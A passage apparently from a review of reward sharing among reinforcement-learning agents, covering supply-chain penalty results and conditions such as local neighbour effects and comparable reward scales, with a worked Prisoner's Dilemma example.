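With high demand, the penalty lowered the combined reward in every case, by 2% to 9%. With low demand, it raised the combined reward in three cases and barely changed it when the factory lied.

Wang and colleagues point out that high demand forces both firms to hold large stocks, which leaves little room to change strategy. The factory never ran out, so the retailer was never penalised for factory shortages. The factory was penalised for the retailer's shortages, but it was already delivering everything the retailer ordered, so the penalty was probably just noise in its reward. With low demand, the firms had more choice, and both held smaller stocks on average with the penalty.

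### Two conditions that remain inferences

For sharing to be useful, agents' interests must conflict, and agents must share enough reward to overcome the conflict. The experiments support these two conditions fairly directly, while two further conditions rest mainly on theory. The evidence against full sharing is good in Cleanup and in large traffic networks, but it doesn't apply generally.

One condition that helps is that an agent's actions mostly affect a few neighbours it can tell apart. The thresholds imply this, because each agent can then keep a large share of its reward however big the network is. Zhao and Li's ring game, where the harm falls on the next two agents, produced a far larger gain than their traffic test. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and neither varied only the number of agents an action affects. Willis and colleagues measured thresholds only for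 equal splitting and left letting agents choose their recipients to future work, so it is still unknown how much more reward agents could keep by choosing recipients in longer games.

Agents should also measure reward on comparable scales. Suppose player B's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma are recorded at ten times their true size. When B defects, B now appears to gain 10 and A to lose 3. If both players give away half their rewards, which would normally ensure cooperation, defecting still raises B's shaped reward by 3.5. B would have to keep less than 23% before it cooperated. Even a central learner would make the same mistake, because the recorded total rises by 7 when B defects. Altmann and colleagues showed that incentives with fixed settings often fail when rewards change scale during training. A permanent mismatch between neighbours is a different problem, which a designer who knows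 the units can correct by rescaling the rewards before training.
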